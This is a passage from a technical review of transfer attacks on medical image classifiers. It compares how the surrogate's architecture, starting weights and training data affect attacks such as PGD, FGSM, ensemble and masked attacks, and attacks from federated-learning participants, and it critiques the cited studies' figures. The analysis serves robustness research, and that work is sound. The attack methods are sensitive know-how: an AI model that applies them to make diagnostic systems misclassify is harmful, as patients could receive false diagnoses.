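- The largest perturbation budget was 16 times the smallest, yet black-box success stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% for transformers. In Bortsova and colleagues' tests, larger budgets usually did more damage.
- The six attacks that used a single surrogate all had average black-box success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%, although they range from one-step FGSM to much more elaborate methods.
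- The rates depended on the target but hardly at all on the surrogate. ResNet-50 misclassified 72.0% to 73.5% of the images whichever other network the attacker used, and Inception-v3 81.2% to 82.4%.

Curl and colleagues interpret the first result as evidence that the success rate is a poor indicator of a perturbation's size. A simpler explanation is that the transferred perturbations changed few labels and the networks were already mostly wrong. The perturbations had some effect on the networks used to make them, since white-box success was higher, at 93.1% to 94.1% for convolutional networks.

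Running the unaltered images through the same networks would show how much of the black-box success came from the attack. Curl and colleagues have put their code and data online, so this check would need no new training.

The same problem affects the CheXpert results, where convolutional networks had a black-box rate of 52.8% and transformers 100%. Curl and colleagues suspect that this gap arises because one X-ray can have several correct labels, but they do not say how many of those labels must be wrong for an attack to count as successful. The transformers' rate of 100% in both the white-box and black-box tests may mean only that they never gave a fully correct answer.

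### Recent tests on trained medical classifiers

Li and colleagues tested attacks between networks that could do the medical task. They fine-tuned four ImageNet networks on HAM10000, reaching 87% to 91% accuracy on its seven classes. Their own attack, LatAtk, changes only the lesion. It maps the image regions that most influence the surrogate's decision and tries to disrupt those regions, on the theory that other networks rely on similar ones.

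The table shows the attack success rate on skin lesion images, with PGD first and LatAtk second. The last row gives the target model's error rate on unaltered images.

| Surrogate | VGG16 target | ResNet50 target | DenseNet target | Inception-v3 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | – | 22.9% / 77.1% | 22.4% / 47.1% | 26.0% / 48.4% |
| ResNet50 | 15.6% / 45.7% | – | 24.0% / 86.0% | 15.6% / 52.6% |
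| DenseNet | 18.2% / 48.6% | 22.4% / 70.1% | – | 29.7% / 46.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 20.8% / 57.3% | 32.8% / 61.2% | 31.3% / 42.8% | – |
| No attack | 12.9% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 9.9% |

Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if the surrogate classified the original image correctly and the target misclassifies the altered one. The target may have misclassified the original too, so some of its ordinary errors count as successes. PGD may therefore have had very little effect on VGG16. LatAtk's success rate was well above the ordinary error rate for every surrogate-target pair, which suggests that a method designed for transfer can overcome much of the disadvantage of using a surrogate with the wrong architecture.

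The best surrogate depended on the attack. ResNet50 had the lowest average success rate with PGD (18.4%) and the highest with LatAtk (61.4%). VGG16, the best surrogate in Su and colleagues' ImageNet tests, came second with both attacks.

Success rates were much higher on retinal photographs. PGD fooled the targets on 54.1% to 93.7% of images in a five-class task, and LatAtk on 78.4% to 93.4%. The article gives the perturbation budget as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, without a clear pixel scale, so it is uncertain whether these attacks were subtle.

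For another attack, VMI-FGSM, the article reports the same success rate, 57.81%, against the ResNet50 skin classifier with all three surrogates, and similar repetitions for other targets. Different surrogates are unlikely to produce identical results, so this is probably a reporting error. The study also didn't test a separately trained surrogate with the same architecture as the target, so it shows that attacks transfer between architectures but not how much an attacker would gain by knowing the target's.

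*Unveiling Hidden Variables in Adversarial Attack Transferability on Pre-Trained Models* (Akhtom, Singh and Chew, 2024) provides weaker evidence from COVID-19 X-rays. The researchers fine-tuned ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0 on the same images, then attacked EfficientNet-B0 with images crafted on ResNet50. At ε = 0.05, FGSM lowered ResNet50's accuracy to 68.4% and EfficientNet-B0's to 50.1%, so the transferred attack did more damage than the white-box one. EfficientNet-B0 labeled every altered image as COVID-19, which could mean that it was sensitive to any noise, but the researchers did not test this with shuffled perturbations. Their test counts also add up to all 5,259 images in the fine-tuning set, so they seem to have tested the networks on images used for training.

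Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) tested attacks transferred from a convolutional network to a transformer in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*. They trained Swin-Tiny, a small transformer, to detect malaria in microscope images, then rounded its weights to 8-bit integers so that it could run on a portable device. Its accuracy was 97.9% on clean images and 81.0% under attacks transferred from MobileNetV3, a compact convolutional network. White-box PGD reduced its accuracy to zero.

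This result is much less alarming than the transformer figures from Curl and colleagues, and it comes from a classifier that works. But it covers only one pair of networks. Hasan and colleagues would have had to attack the same target with a transformer surrogate to show whether the change of network type protected it.

### Attacking with several surrogates

An attacker who does not know the architecture can compute one perturbation on several networks at once. The usual method is to raise the average loss of M surrogates:

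$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}\big(f_m(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad \text{with} \quad |\delta_i|\le\epsilon \ \text{for every pixel } i$$

The earlier toy case, in which each network's gradient has a shared part of length s and a private part of length 1, shows why this can help. Averaging M gradients leaves the shared part unchanged but shortens the private part to 1/√M. The cosine of the angle between the average and the target's gradient is then

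$$\cos\varphi = \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+1/M}\;\sqrt{s^2+1}}$$

With s = 0.5, one surrogate gives a cosine of 0.20, and the attacker has to move the image 4.47 units to cross the target's threshold. Four surrogates raise the cosine to 0.32 and shorten the distance to 2.83. Even an unlimited number could not bring the distance below 2, because the part of the target that the surrogates don't share remains unknown. The calculation assumes that the target shares as much with the surrogates as they share with one another, which may not be true of an unfamiliar architecture.

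Experiments on non-medical images are consistent with this. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), using four surrogates instead of three raised the average success rate over eight targets from 40.6% to 45.2%. With four surrogates, the attack succeeded about 78% of the time against two convolutional networks, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, but only 30% and 34% of the time against two transformers. The fourth surrogate also increased memory use from 13.3 to 18.4 gigabytes. A selective version of the attack matched the four-surrogate average success rate using only 13.3 gigabytes.

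*Medusa* (2025) combines public medical image-text models with more general ones to attack systems that retrieve medical images and text for a language model. The reasoning is that an unknown medical system probably represents images in ways that overlap with the public models. Because these models differ from one another, the method favors perturbations that affect them all consistently. The work supports the strategy, but it doesn't measure how much the strategy would help against image classifiers, since none of the targets are classifiers.

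Curl and colleagues report that an ensemble attack raised black-box success on medical images to 92.3%, 1.1 percentage points below its white-box rate. As they describe it, the attack combines the gradients of every network in the same family, which would include the target. A fair test would leave the target's architecture out of the ensemble, and none of these studies of medical classifiers did.

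## What the attacker's training data adds: other hospitals and public datasets

An attacker who knows a classifier's architecture and starting weights still needs medical images to train a surrogate. How closely those images resemble the target's training images can vary widely.

| The attacker trains the surrogate on | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own images | The developer used a public collection and named it | Most medical transfer studies |
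| Other patients' images from the same source | Another batch of scans from the same hospital | Bortsova and colleagues' split datasets |
| Images from another hospital | Chest X-rays taken with other machines, of other patients | No controlled medical test found |
| A public dataset with different labels | Skin images sorted into eight diagnoses instead of seven | Non-medical images only |

According to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), adversarial examples that fool one model often fool another trained on different data, so long as both perform the same task. But Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that attacks on handwritten digit classifiers transferred substantially less well when the surrogate was trained on a different subset of the images, a result that Bortsova and colleagues cite.

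### How closely a public dataset can match the target's

Sometimes the attacker can download the same images and pretrained weights that the developer used. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* presents a classifier that tells melanomas from moles. According to its data statement, the developers started from ImageNet weights and used the biopsy-verified melanomas and moles in the public HAM10000 collection. An attacker could build a surrogate from the same materials, but might have to guess which images the developers held back for testing.

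In other cases the overlap is partial. A developer may add a hospital's private images to a public collection, or the attacker may choose a collection that contains the target's images and many others. ISIC 2019, a public set of skin images, combines HAM10000 with images from other clinics. The labels also overlap only partly. Li and colleagues list seven diagnoses for HAM10000, while *Reversing Skin Cancer Adversarial Examples by Multiscale Diffusive and Denoising Aggregation Mechanism* (2022) lists eight for ISIC 2019, which has a separate category for squamous cell carcinoma.

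If the developer trained the target only on private images, a public dataset can at most resemble the training data. An attacker who cannot query the target has no direct way to find out whether this is the case.

### Other patients from the same collection

Bortsova and colleagues used their split datasets to test what happens when the surrogate and target are trained on different patients. All the networks in this test started from random weights. The target was trained on one half of the development images. One surrogate was trained on the same half, another on the other half, and a third on a random half of that other half, which was a quarter of the whole set (19,514 images for retinal photographs).

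The table gives the target's average AUC at ε = 0.02 on the −1 to 1 scale.

| Surrogate's architecture | Surrogate's training images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same as target | Same half as target | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same as target | Other half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same as target | Quarter | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different | Same half as target | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
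| Different | Other half | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different | Quarter | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

When the attacker used the target's architecture but trained on the other half of the images, the attack did about 70% as much damage on retinal photographs and chest X-rays as when the attacker trained on the target's own images. On pathology images, it did just over 40% as much. In their discussion, Bortsova and colleagues put the rise in AUC at 30–40% for retinal photographs and pathology, but the values in their table imply a rise of 27% for retinal photographs and 63% for pathology.

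The loss probably occurs because a network learns accidental details of its training images as well as general signs of disease. Two networks trained on the same patients would share some of those details, which would make their gradients more similar. The researchers did not measure this.

Training on different images weakened the attack less when the attacker's architecture also differed from the target's. In that case, different images raised the AUC by 0.11 on retinal photographs, but by only 0.03 on pathology images and 0.01 on chest X-rays, so an attacker would have gained almost nothing by stealing the target's X-rays. Bortsova and colleagues write that a difference in architecture amplifies the loss caused by different data, but the two losses did not reinforce each other, although having both disadvantages did weaken the attack more than having either alone.

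### Differences between the two networks

The supplement by Bortsova and colleagues gives the results for each architecture. In this table, the surrogate and target share an architecture, and each cell shows the target's AUC under FGSM, then under PGD.

| Images and architecture | Same half as target | Other half | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, Inception-v3 | 0.29 / 0.51 | 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.77 |
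| Retina, DenseNet-121 | 0.45 / 0.53 | 0.45 / 0.51 | 0.76 / 0.76 |
| X-ray, Inception-v3 | 0.42 / 0.41 | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.60 / 0.59 |
| X-ray, DenseNet-121 | 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.59 / 0.59 |
| Pathology, Inception-v3 | 0.47 / 0.44 | 0.62 / 0.66 | 0.62 / 0.66 |
| Pathology, DenseNet-121 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.65 / 0.65 |

The average retinal increase of 0.12 came entirely from Inception-v3, for which switching to the other half raised the AUC by 0.24, averaged over the two attacks. For DenseNet-121, the switch made no difference under FGSM and slightly strengthened PGD. On pathology images, the attacker's lack of matching images protected DenseNet-121 far more than Inception-v3. The experiment used a single surrogate for each combination, so chance may account for part of these differences, but the results show that training the surrogate on different patients does not always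 weaken the attack.

Some entries look suspicious. The Inception-v3 pathology surrogates trained on half and on a quarter of the data gave identical results against both the Inception-v3 target and the DenseNet-121 target (0.75 under FGSM and 0.78 under PGD). Two separately trained networks would be unlikely to agree on all four values, so the researchers may have entered one set of results twice. The X-ray results for Inception-v3 surrogates attacking DenseNet-121 contain a similar repetition. The DenseNet-121 surrogates are more reliable evidence of the effect of halving the pathology data because their entries do not repeat.

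### How many images the attacker needs

Halving the attacker's dataset weakened the attack on retinal images, raising the AUC under attack from 0.56 to 0.75 when the attacker used the right architecture. On chest X-rays, the AUC rose by 0.03. On pathology images, the attack became slightly stronger, but only with DenseNet-121 surrogates.

This may be because some tasks are harder to learn from fewer images. Bortsova and colleagues also trained randomly initialized networks on a tenth of the target's half of the data. Compared with training on the full half, clean AUC fell by 0.25 on retinal photographs, 0.11 on chest X-rays and 0.06 on pathology images. The loss from halving the attacker's data was also largest for retinal photographs and smallest for pathology images. A retinal surrogate trained on 19,514 photographs may have been a poor classifier, while 73,728 pathology images were enough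 to learn the task. The published tables do not give the surrogates' accuracy, which would show whether this explanation is correct.

If an attacker's surrogate already diagnoses well, more images of the same kind may add little. If it doesn't, gathering more images could matter more than getting the target's own images.

### Targets trained on a tenth of the data

Many hospitals have only a small private collection of images, but an outsider can download a large public one. To simulate this, Bortsova and colleagues split each dataset into halves with no patients in common. They trained targets on a tenth of one half (3,906 retinal photographs, 3,989 X-rays or 14,892 pathology images) and attacked them with surrogates trained on all of the other half, which gave the attacker about ten times as many images as the developer. Target and surrogate started either both from ImageNet weights or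 both from random weights.

| | Starting weights | No attack | Same architecture | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | ImageNet | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Retina | Random | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chest X-ray | ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Chest X-ray | Random | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Pathology | ImageNet | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Pathology | Random | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The pretrained retinal classifier's AUC fell from 0.88 to an average of 0.13, although the attacker had never seen its training images. PGD was more effective than FGSM. According to the supplement by Bortsova and colleagues, PGD lowered the AUC to 0.08 for Inception-v3 and 0.01 for DenseNet-121, while FGSM lowered it to 0.27 and 0.16.

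The attack barely changed the AUC of the randomly initialized retinal classifier. This is informative even though the classifier had little accuracy to lose, because an effective attack could have reversed its ranking and pushed the AUC well below 0.5.

Pathology gives a fairer test of whether randomly initialized targets trained on few images resist attack, because the classifier worked there, with a clean AUC of 0.81. The attack lowered its AUC by only 0.03. Attacks from surrogates trained on the same other half of the data had lowered AUC by 0.20 for randomly initialized pathology targets trained on ten times as many images. So the smaller training set seems to have made the target harder to attack, perhaps because the network learned different features from those a well-trained surrogate uses.

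Bortsova and colleagues infer that, all else being equal, systems developed on private data are less susceptible to outside attackers than systems developed on public data. This offers hospitals only limited reassurance, because in the retinal experiment an attack on a pretrained network with a standard architecture almost completely reversed the classifier's ranking even though the images were private.

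It is harder to say how much the different images weakened that attack. Pretrained retinal targets fell to 0.00 in the main initialization test, but they had ten times as many training images, and the surrogates were trained on the same ones. The researchers did not use a pretrained surrogate trained on one full half of the data to attack a pretrained target trained on the other half. That comparison would show how much training on the same images helps the attack when both networks start from the same checkpoint.

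### Another hospital changes more than the patients

The researchers made each split by randomly dividing the development set of a single dataset, so both halves had the same mix of cameras or scanners, image processing and labeling rules. If a surrogate were trained at another hospital, its training data could differ from the target's in all of these respects. That hospital's patients might also be older or sicker, and its radiologists might use a different threshold for calling an image abnormal.

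Chest X-rays are well suited to testing this because three large public collections come from different American institutions: ChestX-ray14 from the National Institutes of Health, CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston. No published study seems to have trained a surrogate on one of them and attacked a classifier trained on another while holding the other factors constant.

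The closest studies vary something other than the hospital whose X-rays define the task. Curl and colleagues apply a surrogate and target with no medical training to the same CheXpert images. *S4ST* (2024) describes an attack on ChestX-ray14 classifiers that detect an enlarged heart. The surrogate is a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet, while three of the four targets were pretrained on chest X-rays. Most of the targets also differ from the surrogate in architecture. The test set is small, with 33 positive images out of 500.

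Skin lesion studies have the same gap. Li and colleagues and Curl and colleagues both took their skin images only from HAM10000. *Reversing Skin Cancer Adversarial Examples* uses ISIC 2019, but its attacker has the target's weights, as does the attacker in Minagi and colleagues' work with everyday photographs. Transferring attacks from a surrogate trained on ISIC 2019 to a target trained on HAM10000 would test a change of clinic only if the researchers first removed the images the two datasets share.

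Newer work still makes the convenient assumption that the attacker has the clinical dataset. In their 2026 malaria study, Hasan and colleagues withhold only the architecture from the attacker.

A proper test would need three surrogates for each target: one trained on the target's own images, one on other patients from the same hospital and one on patients from a second hospital. All three should have the same architecture, starting weights, number of images and labels, and the attacked images should come from the first hospital. With Bortsova and colleagues' ChestX-ray14 networks, only the second-hospital surrogate would require new training. The researchers would also have to report how accurately that surrogate classifies the first hospital's X-rays, because a surrogate that misclassifies them before any attack may compute poor perturbations for that reason alone.

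Attacks made with a surrogate trained on another hospital's data or a public dataset would probably transfer less well than attacks made with one trained on other patients from the target's hospital. The outside surrogate differs from the target in all the same ways, plus others. The size of the gap is unknown, and on one non-medical dataset discussed below, less overlap between the attacker's and the target's training data did not hurt the attacker.

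### Hospitals that train a model together

In federated learning, an attack could also come from a dishonest hospital that helps train the model. Several hospitals train one shared model without pooling their images. Each trains the current version on its own patients' images and sends the new weights to a server, which averages them.

Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging*, simulated this with three clients representing hospitals. They divided public brain MRI scans and lymph-node images among the clients. Each client in turn acted as the attacker, taking part in training honestly and then altering test images from its own collection.

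With 40 steps of PGD, the average fooling rate was 33.0% for meningioma and 63.8% for glioma, both brain tumors, and 82.3% for lymph-node images. These averages include the attacker's own model, so they overstate transfer. A more useful measure is the share of images that fooled the attacker's model and then also changed a correct prediction by the other clients, out of all those that fooled the attacker's model. That share was 82% to 91% for FGSM and 75% to 84% for PGD.

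The attacker reaches these high rates without seeing the other clients' images, but it knows the architecture and receives the shared model's weights in every round. The clients' models therefore share a much more recent starting point than an ImageNet checkpoint, and it was already trained for the same diagnosis. An outsider with only another hospital's images would have none of these advantages. The simulated clients also drew on one public dataset per task, so the experiment did not include the equipment differences between real hospitals.

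A follow-up, *The Hidden Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Medical Federated Learning* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023), shows that participating in training can make an attack faster and more effective. The attacker saved gradient information from the shared models of the last ten rounds and used it as the starting point for a perturbation. A single PGD step from there changed 63.9% of meningioma labels in 0.2 seconds, compared with 33.0% in 6.8 seconds for 40 ordinary steps. On lymph-node images, the rates were 90.9% and 82.3%.

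Part of this advantage may come from the settings. The budget was 0.05 and each PGD step was 0.001, so 40 steps could move a pixel by at most 0.04 from its starting value, and 20 steps by at most 0.02. The saved pattern could use the whole budget from the start. A comparison with larger PGD steps would show how much the information from earlier rounds adds.

### Two sources of everyday photographs

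Outside medicine, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, tested surrogates and targets trained on images from separate sources. They collected photographs from both Bing and Google for three two-class tasks (bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women). After checking the images by hand, they kept 10,000 for each task and source. They trained 72 networks that differed in image source, architecture and class balance.

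They conclude that a mismatch in any of the three causes a "non-negligible" loss of attack performance. Architecture seems to have mattered more than image source. Their attacks generally worked better when the surrogate and target had the same architecture, whether or not the photographs came from the same search engine. When the architectures differed, the attacks often nearly failed.

Two features of the design make the change of source look milder than a change of hospital. Alecci and colleagues removed duplicates within each dataset but do not mention checking for photographs that both search engines returned. They also allowed much larger perturbations, accepting a mean structural similarity as low as 0.4, whereas Bortsova and colleagues' altered images averaged at least 0.92 at their chosen perturbation limit.

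They found that class balance affects the attack, which the medical studies have not addressed. When the target had been trained to distinguish men from women on a set with a 20:80 split, the attacker could easily disguise images from the rarer class but had great difficulty disguising those from the common class. If the same held for a screening program, where most patients are healthy, an attacker could hide disease more easily than invent it, as the clinic that wants a false pneumothorax would need to do. However, developers often rebalance medical training data, as Bortsova and colleagues did for retinal photographs, and an attacker would not know whether they had.

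### When the labels differ too

Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, studied attacks in which the attacker knows neither the target's images nor its exact list of classes. One of their motivating examples is a hospital system that estimates pain from facial expressions. A patient seeking drugs could photograph volunteers to build a surrogate model and use it to try to fool the system, but would not know which of the many ways to classify pain the hospital had chosen.

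They tested the idea on images of clothing, animals and other everyday subjects, but no medical images. They trained each network on half of a dataset's classes, using half of its images. This let them vary how many classes the surrogate and target shared, and what fraction of the images in those classes they had in common, from none to all, without changing the amount of training data. The two networks always had the same architecture. The attack was PGD with up to 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.3, which matches Su and colleagues' budget if pixels ranged from 0 to 1. They measured success as the drop in the target's accuracy on test images from the shared classes, averaged over five runs.

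The table gives the correlation between attack success and each kind of overlap. A positive number means that attacks were generally more successful when there was more overlap.

| Dataset | Shared classes | Shared images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 everyday classes) | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 everyday classes) | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 everyday classes) | 0.22 | 0.82 |

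On the two datasets with 100 classes, sharing more images clearly helped the attacker. On CIFAR-10 it hurt, and attacks could do better with no shared images than with identical training sets. Richards and colleagues have no explanation for the changes in the correlation's sign. A correlation measures how consistent a trend is, not its size, so even a correlation of 0.82 does not show how much accuracy the target would lose.

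Results also varied more from run to run when the networks had few classes in common. This matters in a pure transfer attack because the attacker may get only one attempt and could not tell in advance whether a surrogate with mismatched labels would work very well or hardly at all.

To reduce this uncertainty, Richards and colleagues modified PGD. At each step, their masked version hides a random selection of the surrogate's outputs and computes the change to the image, then repeats this 100 times and averages the changes. This prevents the perturbation from depending on a single wrong class, such as a similar breed of dog, that the target may not have. With this attack, the number of shared classes had little effect on success, and success on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet rose steadily with the share of common images. An attacker or a developer could therefore test one unfavorable case, with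 few shared classes and no shared images, and treat the result as a rough lower bound on the attack's success.

Masking would be pointless for a classifier that only decides between pneumonia and normal, because there is just one wrong answer. It could be useful against a skin classifier with seven or eight diagnoses, or with a surrogate trained on a chest X-ray collection that has a different list of findings. Nobody has reported trying it in either case.

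The mismatch in classes also affected a common defense, training on adversarial images, which normally makes the target more robust. When Richards and colleagues trained both networks this way on Mini-ImageNet, the target's accuracy under attack was up to 5.9 percentage points lower than with ordinary training, and the gap widened as the networks shared fewer classes. The share of images they had in common made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that adversarial training prepares a network for attacks built on its own classes, but not for attacks from a surrogate that has learned other distinctions.

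## How the factors compare, and how far the measurements can be trusted

The attacker's gain from matching the target in one respect is the difference between the target's AUC under attack without that match and with it. Bortsova and colleagues attacked an ImageNet-pretrained retinal classifier using surrogates with the same architecture and training images. The classifier's AUC under attack was 0.80 when the surrogate had started from random weights and 0.00 when it had started from ImageNet weights, so matching the initialization lowered the AUC by 0.80.

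The table shows this subtraction for their other averages at ε = 0.02 on the −1 to 1 scale. A larger number means matching helped the attacker more. The published AUCs are rounded to two decimals, so each difference can be off by up to 0.01. In the first four rows, both networks learned from the same images.

| What the attacker matches | Networks | Retina | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
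| Initialization | Pretrained target, same architecture | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Initialization | Pretrained target, different architecture | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Initialization | Random target, same architecture | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Initialization | Random target, different architecture | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Architecture | Both pretrained, same images | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Architecture | Both random, same images | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
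| Architecture | Both random, different images | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Training images | Both random, same architecture | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Training images | Both random, different architecture | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

### Why no single ranking holds

Randomly initialized targets allow the fairest ranking, because the researchers varied all three factors for them. On retinal photographs, initialization mattered most (0.19), followed by training images (0.12) and architecture (0.11). On chest X-rays, architecture (0.16) and initialization (0.15) were nearly equal, and training images mattered least (0.08). On pathology images, architecture mattered most (0.30), followed by training images (0.26) and initialization (0.19).

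The ranking of the factors can also differ between networks within one dataset. According to the supplement by Bortsova and colleagues, matching the images added 0.24 against the randomly initialized retinal Inception-v3, while matching its architecture added 0.17. Against DenseNet-121, matching the images added nothing and matching the architecture added 0.06.

One reason is that the datasets differ in how much pretraining shapes the final network. Another is that each number measures the effect of one particular mismatch. Replacing ImageNet weights with random ones is a drastic change of initialization, while swapping one random half of a dataset for the other is about the mildest possible change of training images. Training the surrogate on another hospital's images would probably make training images look more important. Architecture might look less important if the surrogate came from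 the target's own family, such as a deeper DenseNet.

The effect of matching the architecture also depends on the perturbation budget. The supplement gives results for randomly initialized networks at several budgets. At ε = 0.01, matching the architecture made a difference of 0.10 on retinal photographs, 0.12 on chest X-rays and 0.16 on pathology images. At ε = 0.04, the differences were 0.13, 0.16 and 0.40. Architecture therefore stands out on pathology images mainly at the larger budgets. Bortsova and colleagues tested initialization and training images at only one budget, so their results don't show whether the effects of those factors would change as much.

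### Why the effects do not simply add

On chest X-rays, using the wrong architecture weakened the attack, raising the target's AUC by 0.16, and using different images raised it by 0.08. These increases add up to 0.24, but when the surrogate differed in both respects, the AUC rose by only 0.17, from 0.48 to 0.65. On pathology images, the separate increases add up to 0.56, but the combined increase was 0.33. The effects were roughly additive only on retinal photographs, where the separate increases add up to 0.23 and the combined increase was 0.22.

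The best-matched attack on the randomly initialized pathology classifiers lowered their AUC from 0.87 to 0.41, a drop of 0.46. The factors together could not have reduced that drop by 0.56, because 0.56 is more than the whole drop.

Multiplying the fractions of damage that remain after each mismatch predicts their combined effect somewhat better. On chest X-rays, the matched attack caused damage of 0.27. Using the wrong architecture left about 41% of that, and using different images left about 70%. Their product is 29%, which predicts damage of 0.08 with both mismatches. The observed damage was 0.10. On pathology images, the same calculation predicts 0.07, but the observed damage was 0.13. Some of each perturbation may act on features that almost any network learns for the task, and so survive both mismatches.

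An attacker who starts with neither the architecture nor the images may gain little from getting just one of them. On pathology images, learning only the architecture lowered the AUC from 0.74 to 0.67, and obtaining only the images lowered it to 0.71. Having both lowered it to 0.41.

### The combinations that are missing

The experiments involve four yes-or-no conditions: whether the target is pretrained, whether the surrogate is pretrained, whether they share an architecture, and whether they share training images. For targets trained on a full half of the data, Bortsova and colleagues report results for ten of the 16 possible combinations. The missing six are those in which the training images differ and at least one network is pretrained.

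In one of those six, a hospital fine-tunes an ImageNet model on a large private collection, and an outsider fine-tunes the same ImageNet model on public images. This could very plausibly happen in practice.

The test with small training sets changes both which images the target is trained on and how many. For pretrained chest X-ray classifiers, the AUC under attack was 0.31 when target and surrogate shared a full training set, and 0.58 when the images differed and the target had only a tenth as many. For randomly initialized classifiers, the researchers also measured the effect of changing only the images. The AUC rose from 0.48 to 0.56 with different images, then to 0.63 with a smaller target set. Without that middle value for pretrained classifiers, it is unclear how much of their 0.27 increase came from the different images and how much from the smaller training set.

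Filling the six gaps should only require running the attacks, with no new training. Bortsova and colleagues released all the networks they used, including pretrained targets from one half of the data and pretrained surrogates from the other half.

The much larger grid by Curl and colleagues does not fill the gaps, because it varies neither the starting weights nor the training images.

### How much could be chance

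Bortsova and colleagues' tables have no confidence intervals, which is common in this field. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, found that only 13% of the classification papers at a leading medical imaging conference in 2023 tested for statistical significance. They estimate that confirming an accuracy difference of 0.01 takes at least 4,000 test images.

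By that standard, Bortsova and colleagues' test sets, with 10,644 to 32,768 images, are large enough for the effects in the table. If half of the pathology test images show cancer, Hanley and McNeil's standard formula gives an attacked AUC of 0.41 a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.006. The true interval is probably wider, because many of the images are patches from the same microscope slides.

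Retraining the networks could change the results much more. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty about one trained model's performance from variation in the training procedure, such as different random seeds or training sets. An ordinary confidence interval covers only the choice of test images, so adding intervals to Bortsova and colleagues' tables would not show whether a second set of networks would behave the same way.

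Each average behind the table comes from only two pairs of networks, one for each target architecture. If a pair's attacked AUC varied between retrainings with a standard deviation of 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, the difference between two averages would have a 95% margin of about ±0.10. The retinal effect of initialization (0.80) would be far outside that margin, but the chest X-ray effect of matching the images (0.08) would be within it.

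Several rows also share surrogates. For randomly initialized targets, the gain from matching any one factor is measured against the surrogate that matches on all three. If that surrogate were unusually effective, all three gains would look too large.

The randomly initialized DenseNet-121 pathology classifier had an average AUC of 0.36 under attack from the fully matched surrogate, but between 0.69 and 0.71 when any one of the three factors differed. A strong attack on this classifier may require all three factors to match, or that one surrogate may have been unusually effective by chance. Swapping surrogate and target in the released networks would provide a second measurement.

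Chance matters even more for a single image. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* compared two surrogates that differed only in their random starting weights. Their attack outcomes matched just 27% of the time, excluding examples that fooled none of the 100 targets. The examples lay very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, so perturbations that use a full budget would probably give more consistent results. Still, a stable average AUC would not mean that an attacker could count on fooling the target with a particular X-ray.

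### What the AUC and the attacks leave out

Absolute and relative AUC can give different impressions of an attack's effect. In two tests, Bortsova and colleagues attacked randomly initialized retinal classifiers using surrogates with the same architecture, trained on images from other patients. The AUCs under attack were similar, at 0.56 for classifiers trained on the full half of the data and 0.60 for those trained on a tenth as many images. But the first group had fallen from 0.86, keeping 65% of its clean AUC, while the second had fallen from 0.61, keeping 99%.

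Even 65% overstates how much performance survived, because random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5. The first group kept about 17% of its ability to rank patients, measured by how far the AUC lies above 0.5, and the second kept about 91%. However, the classifier in the second test was already poor before the attack, while the one in the first test had been useful.

The table's retinal value of 0.80 for initialization is the highest possible, because the mismatched surrogate left an AUC of 0.80 and the AUC cannot fall below zero.

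PGD may also have been weaker than it needed to be. When Bortsova and colleagues raised ε from 0.04 to 0.06 for the randomly initialized retinal DenseNet-121, PGD apparently did not use the extra budget. The target's AUC under PGD barely changed (0.41 to 0.40), and the mean structural similarity between original and altered images stayed at 0.92. Under FGSM, that similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.56.

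The researchers attribute PGD's smaller changes to its also optimizing the size of the perturbation, but their formula has no term that rewards a smaller one. Another possible cause is that the surrogate became so confident in the wrong answer that its computed gradient dropped to zero, which would stop the pixels from changing. If this was already happening at ε = 0.02, the retinal PGD results understate what a careful attacker could do.

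The attacks were also untargeted, so the results do not show how often a clinic could obtain a particular false finding out of the 14. In tests on small everyday images, *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* found that an adversarial example fooled 36% of the targets on average, but only 23% gave the same wrong label as the surrogate.

Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 date from 2016 and 2017, and results for them may not carry over to newer networks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reports one test of a basic attack built on four convolutional networks. The attack succeeded at least 99.4% of the time against those same networks, compared with 32.2% against ViT and 65.3% against Swin, which are both transformers.

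### A design that would settle the comparison

Researchers could run a full test on public chest X-rays from two hospitals, A and B. They would keep only the findings that both label, and train a network for every combination in this table:

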